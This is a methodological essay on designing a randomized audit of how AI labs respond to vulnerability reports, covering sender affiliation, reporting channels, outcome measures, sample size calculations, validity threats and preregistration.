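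The main obstacle was getting anyone to read the reports. In 2016 recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports, but owners who read one fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. The 2018 team tried other channels for sites that hadn't responded to email. For exposed repositories, five of 20 phone calls and seven of 30 letters led someone to read the report, compared with none of 48 further emails. These groups are too small to show whether phone calls or letters work better. Contacting 364 sites by hand took about 60 hours.

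Finding the right person should be much easier at an AI lab. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes how hard it is to collect reliable contact details for large numbers of affected parties, but an auditor can look up six labs in an afternoon. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) point out that it is also difficult to get recipients to act once they have been reached. A lab that ignores a report sent to the address it publishes for that purpose can't easily blame the reporter for writing to the wrong place.

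#### Whether the sender matters

The evidence on senders is mixed. In the 2018 survey, 14 respondents remarked that they didn't know the sender or that it had no established reputation. But a digital signature proving who sent the email didn't help. Owners fixed 22.5% of exposed repositories after a signed email and 25.8% after the same email unsigned. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (2016) compared notices from an individual, a university and an anti-malware organization, and found no evidence that a better-known sender led to more cleanup.

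*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* found much larger differences. Letters from legal researchers that presented the problem as a breach of the law led 76.3% of owners to fix it, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy. The messages also differed in medium and argument, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sender contributed. The results may not apply well to AI labs either, because lab staff handle reports as part of their job and may recognize a university or a well-known researcher.

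### A design for six labs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether six labs respond better to reporters who show a university affiliation. She recruits 12 volunteers who work or study at universities but aren't well known. For each lab, she collects 18 real flaws that could do little harm, such as ways of getting a chatbot to write fake product reviews. The lab's rules must prohibit the output, and its reporting policy must cover the flaw. A computer randomly picks 12 of the 18 for the volunteers to report. She leaves the other six unreported as controls until the study ends, then reports them.

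Each volunteer reproduces one flaw at each lab and reports it. In three of her six reports, she gives her university address and position. In the other three, she uses a private address and doesn't mention her job. The computer selects which reports are of each kind, with the constraint that each lab gets six of both. That makes 72 reports, 36 of each kind, and everything in them is true.

Because each volunteer writes in both roles, someone who writes unusually clear reports helps both groups equally. Volunteers write each report before learning which address they will use. They work from the same checklist but use their own words so that the reports look unrelated. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters of their résumés for the same reason.

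This design measures the effect of showing an affiliation. It may understate the advantage of having one, since an engineer could look up a volunteer's name and find her university page. It also can't show how labs treat people who write less polished reports because they never had academic training.

Each lab gets one report a week for 12 weeks. Each two-week period includes one report of each kind, in random order, so a holiday or a product launch should affect both kinds about equally. If each report takes staff two hours to handle, the study takes 24 hours of staff time at each lab.

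Where a lab has a web form, the auditor should submit all 12 reports through it. If the reports are emailed, a spam filter might treat private and university addresses differently, and the auditor would mistake this for a difference in how staff treated them. In the 2018 website study, the researchers could confirm that someone had opened their email at 10% of sites using Google's mail service, compared with 45% of those using Microsoft's. They suspected that Google's spam filter was the reason.

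The auditor could use the same design to compare channels by randomly assigning half of each lab's reports to the form and half to email. That would be fair only at labs that invite this kind of report through both. She could also vary the sender and the channel at once, with three reports per lab for each combination. All 72 reports would then help measure each effect. But she would need about four times as many reports to detect a difference of the same size between the effect of affiliation by email and its effect through the form.

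Using only low-danger flaws limits what the auditor can conclude. A lab that answers these reports slowly may be sensibly handling reports of weapons advice first. It is also unclear whether a lab that favors university researchers in minor cases would do so in serious ones. A strong report may not prevent this favoritism, since the racial gap in the résumé experiment was wider among the stronger résumés.

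### Defining the outcomes

Before sending anything, the auditor writes down what will count as a response and how long each lab has to respond. The deadlines in this section are only examples.

| Outcome | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Any message confirming receipt, including an automatic one | 3 business days |
| Human reply | A message in which someone responds to a specific point in the report | 14 days |
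| Triage decision | The lab accepts the report, rejects it, or calls it a duplicate or out of scope | 30 days |
| Fix | The flaw appears much less often, beyond any change in the unreported flaws | 30 and 90 days |

Acknowledgment is a useful outcome for comparing a form with an email address. Human replies are a better measure for comparing senders, because an automatic system usually sends everyone the same acknowledgment.

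The hardest thing to judge about a reply is whether a person wrote it, since a lab may use its own model to write replies that mention details of the report. The auditor can have two people classify each reply without knowing which address the volunteer used, and can publish how often they disagreed. If they can't tell whether a person wrote a reply, the auditor should record it as uncertain.

### Measuring a fix

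The auditor might test each of the 18 flaws 60 times before anyone reports it, to find out how often it appears, then repeat the 60 attempts 30 and 90 days after the report. She would test the controls on the same schedule. This comes to 3,240 attempts per lab, or 19,440 in all.

Suppose the reported flaws appear in 60% of attempts at first and 20% after 90 days, while the unreported flaws fall from 60% to 45%. Ordinary model updates probably explain about 15 points of the 40-point fall in reported flaws, and the reports would then account for the other 25.

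For a yes-or-no result, the auditor could call a flaw fixed if it appeared in at least half of the attempts before the report and in none of 60 afterward. Meeting the second condition would let her be 95% confident that the flaw's true rate is below 5%. The rule is strict, because a flaw that still appeared 2% of the time would fail it about 70% of the time, even though the lab had clearly improved the model. She should therefore also publish the change in the rate.

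An auditor can learn a lot about a flaw from 60 attempts on it, but those attempts count as only one observation when she compares senders. Treating them as 60 separate results would greatly exaggerate her evidence.

The auditor should use the same settings, account type and wording in each round and spread the attempts over several days, because a lab may briefly test a change on some of its users. The 2018 website study counted a site as fixed only if the flaw did not reappear in the next seven days. If the lab retires the model during the study, the auditor should record that as a withdrawal rather than as a fix.

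The auditor has to compromise when choosing controls, which are flaws left unreported. Controls that closely resemble the reported flaws will respond to model updates in much the same way. But if a report leads the lab to block a whole class of flaws, these controls will improve too, and the audit will underestimate the report's effect. The auditor can use both close matches and less similar flaws. If only the close matches improve along with the reported flaws, a broad repair is a likely explanation.

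### How many reports are needed

The number of reports needed depends mainly on how big a difference the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the true response rates in the two groups, each group needs approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 sets the study's power, or its chance of detecting the difference, at 80% and limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if no difference exists. For acknowledgment rates of 80% and 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.09, or about 36 reports per group, which makes the total of 72 in the design above.

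| True rates | Reports per group | Reports to each of six labs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 12 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 28 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 98 |
| 30% and 10% | 59 | 20 |

The audit therefore cannot reliably detect a small difference, because no auditor could reasonably send 98 reports to each lab. The last row might apply to fixes, which are likely to be rarer than acknowledgments. With 72 reports, the study could miss a threefold difference in how often labs fix flaws.

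The formula also slightly underestimates the number of reports needed. A more cautious test, such as Fisher's exact test, would need about 45 reports per group, or 16 per lab. Labs that treat all reports alike weaken the study further. If two labs answer everything and one answers nothing, only the other three provide evidence about the sender's effect.

#### Differences between labs

The design works with so few labs because each lab gets both kinds of report. A lab that is generally slow will be slow with both, so its slowness doesn't distort the comparison.

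Many interesting features, such as whether a lab pays for reports, vary only between labs. Reports to the same lab tend to have similar outcomes, as posts from the same account may have had in the X audit, so each additional report to a lab adds less information than an independent report would. With m reports per lab and a correlation of ρ between outcomes at the same lab, an audit needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many reports as it would if outcomes were independent. For 12 reports per lab and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 11 × 0.3, or 4.3.

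The auditor would then need about 155 reports per group instead of 36. At 12 reports per lab, that means 13 labs that pay for reports and 13 that don't, and there aren't that many frontier labs. Sending more reports to each lab would barely help, because she would need 22 labs in total even if she could send each one an unlimited number. With six or seven labs, she can describe how those with and without bounties behave, but she can't establish that the bounties cause the difference.

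#### What a few reports can show about one lab

At the usual 95% confidence level, a single unanswered report, like Barton-Cooper's, is consistent with a lab that answers up to 95% of reports, since even that lab would leave 5% unanswered. Three unanswered reports in a row would lower that limit to 63%, and 12 would lower it to 22%.

Twelve reports are also too few to rank most labs. If a lab answers six of 12, its true response rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, so a lab that answers nine might be no better. The auditor can publish each lab's results with these ranges, but a ranking would suggest more precision than she has.

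### Threats to the results

#### Recognition

Staff who notice a series of similar minor reports may guess that someone is testing them and start answering more carefully. Using 12 senders and spreading the reports over 12 weeks makes this less likely. After the study, the auditor can ask each lab whether anyone suspected a test, and when. If the sender's effect is about the same when only reports from before that date are counted, staff suspicion probably didn't cause it.

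#### Duplicate reports

Somebody else may already have reported the same flaw. If the lab closes the volunteer's report as a duplicate, the auditor should still count that as a triage decision. If the lab fixes the flaw, it may be responding to the earlier report, so the overall share of fixes could overstate what the volunteers achieved. Random assignment should spread duplicates fairly evenly between the two groups, so the comparison between them remains fair. The auditor can remove the most obvious duplicates by searching public forums beforehand.

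#### Reports that affect one another

In the 2016 website study, one administrator who received a report about a single site also fixed several others. In another case, someone repaired a script that nine sites shared, which removed the same flaw from all of them on the same day. All nine happened to be in notified groups, so this one repair made the reports look more effective than they were.

The same could happen at a lab if one new filter blocks several of the 12 reported flaws. To reduce this risk, the auditor should choose flaws that seem to have different causes. If some turn out to share a repair, she should count them as one. In the extreme, if each lab's 12 flaws came from only four causes, the study would have 24 independent repairs to analyze instead of 72.

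An engineer who has just dismissed three minor reports may also give the fourth less attention, whoever sent it. The random order stops this from favoring one group, but the reduced attention may still lower the response rate for both.

#### Silent fixes

A lab may reply to a report without fixing the flaw, or fix it without replying, so the auditor should retest every flaw regardless of the lab's response and publish the numbers of replies and fixes side by side. A lab that answered four of 12 reports but fixed ten flaws has a communication problem, which is less serious than answering ten and fixing four. The auditor can't prove that a particular report led to a silent fix, but if reported flaws disappear much more often than the controls, some of the reports must have led to fixes.

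### Preregistration and a right of reply

With four outcomes, two features and six labs, an auditor could make 48 comparisons. Even if neither the sender nor the channel had any effect, she would expect two or three of the comparisons to be significant at the 5% level by chance. She could then publish those in good faith, believing the effects were real.

Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, before the study begins. The plan should name one main outcome, such as a human reply within 14 days, define what counts as a repair, and specify the statistical test and how to treat uncertain cases. It can list other comparisons as exploratory. A registry can keep the plan private until the study ends, so preregistration needn't warn the labs.

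Good researchers can benefit from planning their analysis in advance. Li acknowledges that the network experiment's team chose its main statistical test only after the experiment, which could have introduced a bias that the team had no practical way to assess. But a plan can't prevent ordinary mistakes. The 2018 website study originally contained incorrect graphs, and nobody noticed until 2022. Publishing the dates, classifications and analysis code, but not the reported flaws themselves, would let others find such errors sooner.

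A right of reply lets each lab check the auditor's record before publication. The auditor might send each lab its results and allow three weeks for corrections. The lab could show that it had answered a message that went astray, or that it had fixed a flaw on a certain date. It could also explain a decision that looks like neglect from outside. In the network experiment, 12 operators replied that the reported firewall flaw wasn't one. Six said they had left the access open on purpose, five no longer used the addresses in the same way, and one was running a decoy to attract attackers.

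The auditor should correct factual errors and publish the lab's explanation beside its results, but the lab shouldn't be able to block publication or change the definitions afterward. If the lab claims to have read a report on the first day without replying, the auditor can ask for the dated entry in its tracking system. Some labs won't respond. Stock and colleagues sent a reminder and an offer of help to the operators of 360 WordPress sites where someone had read a report but the flaw remained. Only 15 answered. Six of them thought the repair was unnecessary, and three didn't know that a report had arrived.
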